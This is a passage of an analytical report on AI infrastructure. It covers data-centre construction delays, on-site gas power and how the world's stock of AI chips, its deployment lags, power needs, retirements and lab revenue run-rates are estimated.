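**Grid connections.** At Abilene, an existing 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, but the other six needed a 1 GW substation. According to Epoch AI, the larger substation was unfinished in September 2025 and looked complete only in late July 2026. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished from outside in March, two months before Epoch AI counts them as operational.

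**Transformers and turbines.** Transformers lower grid voltage to a level the data centre can use, and a site that generates its own electricity also needs turbines or engines. This equipment can arrive last. At Prometheus, Meta put up weatherproof tents to hold its servers. Five looked structurally complete in May 2026, while work continued on the gas plant next door. At the end of August, infrared video showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents that plant serves, and turbines with 69% of its rated capacity were running. Twelve more tents further north were also finished. Six were waiting for a plant due in November, and the other six may wait for one due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after Meta finished the tents.

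**Chip packaging and memory.** Most AI chips package a processor together with stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of packaging capacity or memory can delay a whole server. These shortages are hard to detect from outside. The histories of the five sites mostly point to unfinished power and cooling equipment, but that is also the equipment that satellites can see. Chip shortages may explain some of the time between a building's completion and its first use.

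Opposition from local residents and officials can stop a project before construction begins, so it probably matters more for cancellations than for delays at half-built sites. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, set aside an Amazon proposal because of "unanswered questions". Data Center Frontier's *The AI Infrastructure Split Screen* (2026) describes a single week in which a project was rejected in Palm Beach County, Florida, and protests were planned in more than 20 states. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the Stargate site in Michigan has also met local opposition.

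**Finance.** In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of five hyperscalers, including Oracle, was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies can still borrow, and Microsoft blamed its lower spending on late deliveries. Finance may be a tighter limit for smaller developers and for projects that need several partners to raise money together. None of the delays at the five sites has an obvious financial cause.

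### Does on-site gas shorten the wait?

A developer that builds its own gas plant can start a data centre without waiting for the utility to finish its studies and build new lines. Gas turbines and engines come in fairly small units, so the developer can install a few at a time and open the buildings in stages. The site still needs a gas supply and an air permit. xAI put its turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

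Opening a cluster sooner can earn enough extra rent to justify a more expensive source of power. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Anthropic rents about 325,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,800 per chip. At that price, opening a cluster of 110,000 chips one month earlier brings in about $420 million of rent.

At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid long waits for a grid connection, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of private generation under construction for Stargate. Some of it relies on equipment with little record at this scale. The New Mexico site, for example, will use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, and most of the manufacturer's installations before the AI boom were below 10 MW.

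A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators, because it can't draw backup power from the grid. According to Cleanview, each of the first two gas plants at Prometheus is rated at 200 MW but has 30 generating units that can together produce up to 258 MW. The two plants also have a combined total of about 173 MW of batteries.

On-site gas usually shortens the wait for power but doesn't eliminate it. At Colossus 2, the first cluster was running within eight months of land clearing, but at Prometheus the server buildings were ready before the power plants. On-site gas can also bring legal trouble. xAI's turbines led to a federal lawsuit under the Clean Air Act, and the Department of Justice intervened to keep the plant running.

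### Fast growth despite the delays

Despite delays at some sites, the largest sites have grown very quickly. The highest IT power Epoch AI has recorded at a single site rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at Google's Papillion data centre in Nebraska, to 946 MW in June 2026, at Colossus 2. These two points give a doubling time of eleven months, and a trend fitted to all the successive records gives ten.

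Live power can grow steadily even if sites are often late. If every site is four months late, live power reaches each level four months later but grows at the same rate. With a doubling time of ten months, it is then 2^(−4/10), or 76%, of what the original schedules would give. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer.

Delays also don't always show up in the IT power record, because it follows whichever site is furthest ahead. New Carlisle set a record in March 2026 despite missing its January forecast, and Colossus 2 overtook it in June. The other three sites in the November forecast could have been a year late without changing the record.

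The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100e. Some of the individual estimates were wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI's list showed Prometheus taking the record on 28 May with about 760,000 H100e, but the current estimate for that date is 419,000. This correction doesn't change the overall trend, since growth from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1.475 million in late November 2026 is still one doubling about every seven months.

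Some power also came on time or early. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms that the first phase at Fayetteville began operating in October 2025, in line with the date Epoch AI inferred from satellite images. Colossus 2 is now ahead of schedule. In August 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to add its next 585 MW in February 2027, but about 300 MW of this had arrived by late November.

### Discounting a project by its stage

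These results suggest how much to discount a project's unfinished power at each stage. The discounts apply only to phases due within the next twelve months, since a 2 GW campus may have only 200 MW due in that time.

| Stage today | Weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction at a site that is already partly live | 80% | The five sites in the November 2025 forecast |
| Under construction at a site with nothing live | 40% | Illustrative |
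| Contracted, construction not started | 5% | Illustrative |
| Announced only | 1% | Illustrative |

The 80% comes from five large American sites, where that share of the 3.6 GW still to come in November 2025 was live a year later. With so few sites, it is a starting point at best. Projects not yet under construction get low weights because building takes time. Epoch AI found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. At CoreWeave, 48% of inactive contracted power became active within a year. That share falls between the first and third rows, which makes sense because CoreWeave's contracts cover sites at different stages.

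Suppose a developer has 500 MW live and says it will have 2,500 MW in a year. Of the extra 2,000 MW, 400 MW is in unfinished buildings at its live campus, 600 MW is under construction at a new site, and 1,000 MW is under contract but not yet being built.

500 + (400 × 0.8) + (600 × 0.4) + (1,000 × 0.05) = 1,110 MW

The developer would probably have less than half the power it promised. The least certain input is the 40% for the new site. Using 20% would lower the forecast to 990 MW, and 60% would raise it to 1,230 MW, so data on how often new sites open their first phase on time would be the most useful to collect.

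## How is the world's stock of AI chips estimated?

Nobody outside the industry can count AI chips directly, because the chips are in closed buildings and their makers rarely publish unit sales. Where it can, Epoch AI therefore divides a vendor's revenue from AI chips by an estimated price per chip. Adding up the results gives an estimate of the compute stock based on chips sold, so it includes some chips that are not yet running or have since been retired.

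In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). At full load, those chips would draw over 10 GW, not counting servers and cooling. The figure was already out of date because the Nvidia and Google data stopped around the end of October 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated the stock at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

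### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, so its figures matter most. Each quarter it reports its data-centre revenue, split into "compute" and networking. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

The next step is to divide this revenue between generations of chip. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give many details on earnings calls. The Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) brought in about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024, and the Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300) replaced it during 2025. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, and a quarter later it said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue.

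Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia has no public price list. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000–40,000. Most buyers get the chip in a rack of 72, which SemiAnalysis priced at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million per rack, or $36,000 per chip. The rack prices include networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and sometimes parts from other suppliers. Epoch AI settled on $33,000–42,000 per chip.

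These numbers are enough to estimate how many Blackwell chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024. The calculation below uses a hardware share of 97% and the geometric mean of the price range. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran from 28 October to 26 January, so 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024.

- Hardware revenue: $11 billion × 0.97 = $10.7 billion
- Price per chip: √($33,000 × $42,000) ≈ $37,200
- Chips sold in the fiscal quarter: $10.7 billion ÷ $37,200 ≈ 287,000
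- Chips sold between October and December: 287,000 × 65/91 ≈ 205,000

The table Epoch AI published in January 2026 gives 201,198 chips, or about 508,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 172,000 to 235,000 chips. The calculation gives 181,000 chips at the highest price and 231,000 at the lowest, so most of the uncertainty comes from price.

The last step assumes that Nvidia sold chips at a steady rate throughout the quarter. But Blackwell sales were rising fast, so January's sales were probably higher than this assumes, and the figure for 2024 is probably a little high. The next quarter's figure offsets the error, so the running total isn't affected.

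### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. For Blackwell, he was counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each Blackwell chip has two, so his figure equals 3 million chips as Epoch AI counts them. The last row of the table converts both sets of figures at 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip.

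| Shipped through October 2025 (millions) | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 | 4 | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 | 3 | −15% |
| All chips | 6.84 | 7 | −2% |
| H100e | 10.7 | 11.6 | −7% |

The errors almost cancel in the number of chips but not in computing capacity, because the model is short of the more powerful chip.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million. It can't explain the Blackwell difference, because 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. At the model's average price of about $29,000, the extra 300,000 Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion, which would buy about 220,000 Blackwells, or half of the shortfall.

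Lower Blackwell prices could explain the whole gap. The model uses about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue and an average price of $39,000 per chip. At $33,000 per chip, the same revenue would cover 3 million chips. That would be a surprisingly low average, because it is the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the cheaper of the two main versions. But some customers bought standalone B200s or the less powerful B100, which cost less. A mix of these explanations seems most likely. If cheaper and weaker versions were a large share of sales, the gap in H100e would also be smaller than 7%.

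The match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly on the basis of Huang's unit count. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which at that price would mean 5 million chips. The Blackwell comparison, where the model's error was 15%, is a better test of the method.

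### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPU chips and buys most of them through Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and 65–70% of it came from custom processors. Meta spent about $1 billion of that, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. A similar calculation for 2025 gives about $12 billion.

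There is no market price for a TPU that only Google buys, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make. It adds up the processor, memory, packaging and supporting parts, which come to $4,600–5,500 for a TPUv7, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

- Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)
- $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chip's price is $12,000. Broadcom's margin could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 65%, so the $12,500 estimate could be as low as $10,000 or as high as $14,300. Other published estimates for the chip range from $8,000 to $13,000.

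The split between TPU versions relies heavily on conversations with experts, because Google says little about it. Mistaking one of the newest versions for another hardly affects the estimate of compute. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys 244,000 of the cheaper TPUv6e, which provide 226,000 H100e of compute, or 83,000 of the TPUv7, which provide 194,000 H100e. Confusing new chips with old ones causes a larger error, since the same money spent on the earlier TPUv5e buys only about 74,000 H100e.

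Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of TPUs shipped rose about 65% between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, while their total computing capacity doubled. Broadcom's third quarter ended around the beginning of August, so that quarter's chips shipped mostly in the spring and early summer.

Amazon's Trainium chips show how wrong an estimate can be when it isn't based on revenue. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, and was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

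The original estimate relied heavily on two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks these sites had about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Getting from there to a world total meant guessing that 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was at those sites and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 capacity. These ranges imply that the two sites held 42–77% of the total. If the site counts and Amazon's figure are both right, the true share was about 74%.

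Epoch AI now uses 1.4 million, although "landed" could mean either delivered or running. The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, which was under 5% of the world total at the time, but it matters much more for estimates of Amazon's or Anthropic's capacity.

For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's total output at 200,000 chips, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI gives the most weight to SemiAnalysis and arrives at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figures convert to about 390,000, well below that interval. The interval therefore captures little of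 the risk that Epoch AI chose the wrong analyst, and Epoch AI advises against taking the intervals for Huawei's unit counts too literally.

The remaining two vendors in the database are smaller. AMD said its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but it normally reports them together with ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes exact unit sales in its annual report. Excluding small chips for other devices, it sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, which amount to only 29,000 H100e.

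### How wide are the ranges, and what is missing?

The upper bound of a 90% interval is usually about twice the lower, but the ratio varies a lot by chip. It is 1.4 for Nvidia's Hoppers in the third quarter of 2024 and more than three for the TPUv7 a year later, when production had just begun. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium.

Adding vendors together reduces the percentage error, because a mistake about Broadcom's margin is largely unrelated to a mistake about Huawei's output. Adding quarters for one vendor helps less, because many of them rely on the same assumptions. If Nvidia's true prices were 10% lower than assumed throughout, the database would be missing 10% of the chips Nvidia sold. Nvidia accounts for 60% of the recorded total, so correcting this would raise the world figure by about 7%.

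The database also leaves out Meta's own processors, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's AI chips, chips from start-ups such as Cerebras, and gaming chips, some of which people use for AI. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its processors, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Little is public about Maia. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 AI chips in 2025 and probably sold fewer. Epoch AI thinks the omitted families of AI chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, partly because it would expect to have heard of any larger vendor. The omissions make the total slightly too low, and the omitted share could grow if more companies switch to their own designs.

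Epoch AI used customs records, along with estimates of China's own production, to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. By its count, 72% of the computing capacity went to the United States and about 10% to China. Customs records help in estimating each country's share, but they don't replace the estimate of the world total.

### How fast is the stock growing?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October, Josh You found a lower rate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, with the computing power sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A two-year forecast would multiply quarterly sales by 10.9 at the January rate and by 6.3 at the October rate.

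Both estimates come from quarterly sales, although the January one describes total capacity. They differ mainly because one trend begins in 2022 and the other in 2024, so only the first includes the surge in 2023. Sales of new compute grew about sixfold that year, when the H100 was new and companies were rushing to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT.

Fitting an exponential trend to different parts of the January table shows how much the choice of data matters:

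| Quarterly sales used in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All vendors, January 2022 to September 2025 | 3.9× |
| The same, plus the incomplete fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.4× |
| Nvidia and Google only, January 2022 to September 2025 | 3.5× |
| All vendors, January 2024 to September 2025 | 2.7× |

Starting the window in 2024 lowers the growth rate from 3.9 to 2.7, even with only the data available in January. The choice of window therefore explains most of the apparent slowdown between January and October. Only the remaining drop from 2.7 to 2.5 could reflect sales after September 2025 or later corrections to the data.

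An incomplete final quarter can also lower the trend. In the January table, the fourth quarter of 2025 includes only about a month of Nvidia and Google sales, and treating it as complete lowers the result to 3.4. That is close to the published 3.3, so the incomplete quarter may have affected the January estimate.

Changes in coverage have the opposite effect. The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so their earlier sales appear as zero. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect because these vendors accounted for less than 10% of production as of the first quarter of 2024. That share is about right for the running total, but the trend uses quarterly sales, and the three vendors made up a quarter of the compute recorded for those three months. Excluding them entirely reduces estimated growth from 3.9 to 3.5.

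The estimated growth rate can be even lower over a longer period. In an earlier estimate that covered only Nvidia and went back to 2019, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the company's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year. The rate was lower because the period included several years before the boom.

Forecasters also need to know whether a growth rate describes the stock or new sales. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The two rates would be equal only after a long period of steady growth.

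New generations of chip make the trend uneven. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales of the chips in the January table rose only 14% by unit count but doubled in H100e, because buyers were moving from Hopper to Blackwell. At the prices in that table, one H100e of computing capacity cost $25,000 when bought as an H100 and about $14,600 when bought as a B200, so buyers who switched got 70% more capacity for the same money.

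This boost happens once per generation. The later B300 counts for the same number of H100e as the B200, because both chips have the same 8-bit rating, but it costs roughly 10–20% more. H100e growth can therefore slow even if spending keeps rising at the same pace.

The October estimate ended during such a lull. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has begun shipping, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognised any revenue from it by the end of July 2026. Some evidence suggested that growth had slowed further within the period since 2024, but it wasn't statistically significant. A forecaster who treats 2.5 as a permanent slowdown could underestimate growth once Rubin sales enter the data, and one who fits a trend to the first few Rubin quarters would probably overestimate it.

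### What does H100e leave out?

H100e measures a chip's speed but not its memory, which buyers also pay for. The H200 and the H100 each count as one H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI estimates that this difference could add about $4,000 to the H200's price. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, and this extra memory doesn't raise its H100e value either.

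The H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on China, has a larger gap between price and rating. It counts as only 0.15 H100e but sold for around $12,000, nearly half the price of an H100. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, which probably raised the price, but they also seem to have valued qualities besides the chip's peak speed.

Memory matters especially for inference, which means running a finished model for users. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chips have to read the model and a stored record of the conversation from memory, and they can spend more time waiting for data than calculating. AI agents add to this load because they work through long tasks in many steps. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tool results make an agent's input very long, much of that input is repeated at every step, and each output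 is often only a few hundred tokens. The number of agents a system can run then depends largely on how well it stores and reuses this input.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li applied the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI released in November 2026, to the chip-sales data. In a year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the chips could do about 77% more agent work per H100e.

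Part of the recent lull may thus come from measuring capacity in H100e. The move to the B300 added memory that helps with inference, but this did not raise the H100e figure. A forecast of how many AI agents the world can run should use the inference index, or at least assume that capacity will grow faster than H100e. However, the index is suited to that kind of work, and another mix of tasks would give a different growth rate. H100e is probably a better guide to training, which usually uses more of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

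Even peak speed is uncertain for some chips. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit figure, as it is for the 910B. If the 910C were no faster at 8-bit work than at 16-bit, its contribution for 2025 would fall from 460,000 H100e to 230,000.

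## How far do estimates of the compute stock run from what is running?

Two lags make a published count of AI chips sold differ from the number running today. The reporting lag makes the count too low, because vendors have sold more chips since the data ended. The deployment lag is the time between a vendor recording a sale and the chip running in a data centre. It makes the count too high, because some of the counted chips are still in storage, in transit or being installed. The size of both errors depends on how fast the stock is growing.

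### From chips sold to chips running

Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If every chip takes one quarter to start working, only those sold by the end of September were running on that date, or about 16 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take two quarters, only those sold by the end of June were running, or about 12 million.

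A one-quarter lag removes the last quarter's sales. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts these at about 4.5 million H100e, of which Nvidia sold 2.96 million. Subtracting the 4.5 million from 20 million leaves 15.5 million, which is close to 16 million given the rounding.

If there are no quarterly figures, a general rule gives an approximate answer:

running stock = sold stock × g^(−L)

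Here *g* is the yearly growth of the stock and *L* is the deployment lag in years. The stock tripled in 2025, so *g* is 3:

- One quarter: 20 million × 3^(−0.25) = 15.2 million
- Two quarters: 20 million × 3^(−0.5) = 11.5 million

Both results are slightly low because the rule assumes steady growth. A stock that triples steadily over a year grows by 32% a quarter, but this stock grew by only about 25% in the last quarter of 2025. Dated sales figures, where they exist, are therefore better than the rule.

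If two companies take equally long to get new chips running, the one whose stock is growing faster has a larger share of its chips not yet running. Google's stock of AI chips grew 3.7-fold in 2025 and Meta's grew 2.8-fold. Using the same range of lags for both, Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 75% of Meta's were running at the end of the year. With steady growth and a lag of one quarter, the shares would be 72% and 77%.

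The assumed lag between a chip's sale and its operation also affects estimates of each lab's share of the world's compute. Dividing a lab's running chips by all chips sold understates its share. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e available at the end of 2025, which is 9% of the 20 million sold, but 11% of the total running if the lag is one quarter and 14% if it is two.

Even the 1.7 million depends partly on the lag. OpenAI disclosed its power but not its chips, so Epoch AI had to infer which chips OpenAI was running. A longer lag implies more of the older Hopper chips, which do less computing per watt. This uncertainty alone could make the compute per watt 17% lower or 16% higher than the central estimate.

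### Bringing an old figure up to date

Reporting lags can be longer than deployment lags. When Epoch AI published its estimate of growth in chip sales on 29 October 2026, Nvidia's latest results only ran to July, so the newest Nvidia sales data were three months old. Estimates of who uses the chips take longer still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) came out on 9 September with figures for the previous December. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the two years to that December. At the same pace, it would have grown another 2.6-fold by the time the estimate came out.

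Multiplying a figure for chips sold by g^R, where *R* is the age of the data in years, brings it up to date. The age runs from the date the data describe, which can be months before publication. The 20 million figure for the end of 2025 was 0.93 years old on 5 December 2026.

For 2026, *g* must again be the growth of the stock, not of quarterly sales. The stock's tripling to 20 million H100e means that vendors sold about 13 million in 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, about a 2.7-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure, 2.6-fold, for the latest year's growth in compute capacity.

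- Sold by 5 December 2026: 20 million × 2.7^0.93 ≈ 50 million
- Running, with a one-quarter lag: 50 million × 2.7^(−0.25) ≈ 39 million
- Running, with a two-quarter lag: 50 million × 2.7^(−0.5) ≈ 31 million

Both corrections fit into one formula:

running today = published stock × g^(R − L)

The two errors cancel out when the age of the data equals the deployment lag. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of more than 15 million H100e was based mostly on data to October, so it was too low for chips sold by January. But if chips take a quarter to deploy, it was about right for the number running when it was published.

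Older figures are also more sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Updating the 20 million figure to December 2026 gives 47 million at 2.5-fold growth and 61 million at 3.3-fold, a gap of about 30%. If the figure were only three months old, the gap would be 7%.

### How long does a chip wait?

There is little direct evidence on deployment lags. Epoch AI assumes the lag is probably between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. That range implies that between 12 and 18 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

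The best evidence comes from CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money. By late 2025, it was doing this "within weeks". If the whole industry had cut its lag from three months to one, the running stock would have had a one-off increase of about 20% on top of its normal growth. But CoreWeave is only one company, and it may be faster than most because its main business is renting out chips.

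CoreWeave's figures also leave out part of the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and a cloud company running it. Many Nvidia chips go first to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers, and Nvidia can record the revenue before a cloud company receives them. A 2023 article cited by Epoch AI estimated that servers Nvidia sold ready-built brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. For the other chips, the delay includes assembly and a second delivery as well as installation, so even a company that installs servers within weeks may be running chips that Nvidia sold months earlier.

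It is unclear whether the counts for Amazon and Huawei describe chips sold or chips already running. If the chips are already running, subtracting some to allow for a deployment lag would undercount them. The effect on the world total is small, since Amazon and Huawei together accounted for about 350,000 of the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025.

New generations of chip can take much longer to install. In early 2025, racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips reportedly overheated, which delayed many installations by months after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table provides a rough upper limit on the effect of such delays. Vendors had sold 9.6 million H100e by the end of March 2025, so with a one-quarter lag, that amount would have been running by the end of June. About 1.3 million of it came from Blackwell chips sold between January and March.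 If all of those chips had taken another quarter to install, the amount running at the end of June would have been 8.3 million H100e, or 14% lower.

The real loss was probably smaller, because the overheating did not affect every installation. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the newer GB300. But Nvidia has begun shipping its Rubin generation, so the one-quarter assumption is less trustworthy than usual until those systems are running reliably.

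### Why one average lag can mislead

Some chips start work within weeks and others wait much longer. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. Suppose vendors have sold 20 million H100e and the stock has tripled in the past year. The median lag is one year, so the simple rule gives 6.7 million running. The correct calculation treats the two groups separately:

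- Chips that start immediately: 1/3 × 20 million = 6.7 million
- Chips that wait a year: 2/3 × 6.7 million = 4.4 million
- Total running: 11.1 million

Using the average lag of eight months instead of the median gives 9.6 million, which is still too low. When sales are growing fast, most chips are recent, so those that start quickly make up a large part of the running stock. Mathematically, the average of g^(−L) is always at least as large as g^(−L) at the average lag.

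The error is much smaller for more realistic lags. If half the chips take half a quarter to start running and the other half take two quarters, the correct answer is 14.5 million, and using the average lag gives 14.2 million. Variation of this size therefore matters much less than not knowing the average. It would become serious only if many chips sat in warehouses for a year or more.

A lag that changes over time can also hide a slowdown. If the average wait rose from one quarter to two during a year in which the sold stock tripled, the running stock would grow only 2.3-fold, and chip sales would not reveal the difference. Construction delays, which are common at the largest sites, could cause this.

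Epoch AI argues that a bottleneck in installing chips would eventually reduce sales, because companies that cannot install the chips they have will stop buying more. Strong sales therefore suggest that the industry had no severe installation problem in the recent past. Buyers might stockpile chips for a while to secure future supply, but doing so indefinitely would be irrational or too expensive.

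This argument is more convincing for 2024 than for the past few months, since buyers need time to change their orders. It also applies only to severe bottlenecks. If the stock is tripling each year, a rise in the average wait from three months to six would reduce the running stock by about 25%, and buyers who expected to need the chips soon might keep ordering anyway.

### How much power would the chips need?

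Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The 30 GW is therefore facility power, of which the chips alone account for about 12 GW. Epoch extrapolated some of the last quarter's sales from earlier growth.

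The power estimate assumes that every chip is running at full load, so it needs a correction for chips not yet deployed. The correction is smaller than for compute because the newest chips, which are the most likely to be awaiting deployment, account for a smaller share of total power than of total compute. In the January table, Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,200 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, or about 470 watts per H100e, compared with 700 for the H100.

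In the same table, the chips sold by the end of 2024 have a combined power rating of 5.4 GW, or 13.5 GW with the 2.5 multiplier. So power grew by a factor of about 2.2 in 2025, while compute tripled.

| Deployment lag | Compute running (million H100e) | Facility power needed (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 |
| One quarter | 16 | 25–27 |
| Two quarters | 12 | 20–22 |

The lower power figures come from the rule with *g* = 2.2. The higher ones come from the January table, which included Amazon chips that Epoch AI later removed.

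The 25–27 GW estimate for a one-quarter lag refers to capacity. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, the average draw would be about 15–22 GW. Grid connections have to be planned around the capacity figure, but the average is the right basis for estimating annual electricity use.

The 2.5 multiplier adds about as much uncertainty as the lag. Using Epoch AI's figures for servers and other computing equipment, with a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the multiplier would be 2.5–2.9 for an H100 and 2.1–2.4 for a GB200. Applying a single multiplier from this range to every chip gives a total between 25 and 35 GW. The true value is probably closer to the middle, because the stock contains both generations. The multiplier will fall as newer systems replace older ones, so keeping it at 2.5 may overstate future power needs.

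### When would retirements matter?

Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, although their lifespan is disputed. Leaving retired chips in the totals makes little difference now, since the chips sold in 2022 are only about 0.3 million H100e, or 1.4% of the stock at the end of 2025. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had stopped working, the total would fall by only 8%.

Retirements affect power more than compute, because older chips use more watts for the same computing. Chips sold in 2022 account for about 3% of the rated power, twice their share of compute.

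If the stock grows *g*-fold every year, the share of chips older than *T* years is g^(−T). This is also the share that would have retired if every chip lasted exactly *T* years:

| Yearly growth of the stock | Retired if chips last 3 years | Retired if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2-fold | 13% | 2% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 9% |

A slowdown in sales would take several years to have this effect, because most chips would still be too new to retire. Suppose sales stay at 33 million H100e a year after 2026 and chips last four years. By the end of 2028, total sales would have reached about 119 million H100e, but only the 7 million sold before 2025 would have retired. By the end of 2030, total sales would be 185 million and the working stock 132 million. From then on, retirements would match new sales, so the working stock would stop growing while total sales kept rising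 by 33 million a year.

Owners might also replace chips before they wear out, especially where power is scarce. A100s, the main Nvidia chips before the H100, need about 1,270 watts of rated power for each H100e of computing. Replacing them with B200s would provide about 2.7 times as much computing for the same chip power. But owners have good reason to keep old chips when new ones are hard to get. Hourly rental prices for graphics processors rose about 30% in 2026 up to May, which made even older machines more valuable.

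## How is a lab's revenue run-rate built, and what does it leave out?

The number of chips running shows how much computing the world has, but not what customers pay to use it. The usual measure of customer spending is the run-rate, a recent period's revenue multiplied by the number of such periods in a year. A lab that earned $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $5 billion over the past year. Recognised revenue, by contrast, is the amount a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended.

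### From a few weeks of sales to a yearly figure

No accounting standard defines run-rate, so companies choose the period and decide what to include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. The technology news site The Information reported in early 2026 that OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13. Anthropic's formula treats usage and subscriptions separately, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by the software developer Willison (2026):

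run-rate = (usage sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscriptions × 12)

The period matters even when sales are flat. Suppose a lab sells exactly $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year.

| Method | Run-rate |
|---|---|
| February × 12 | $33.6 billion |
| Four weeks × 13 | $36.4 billion |
| March × 12 | $37.2 billion |

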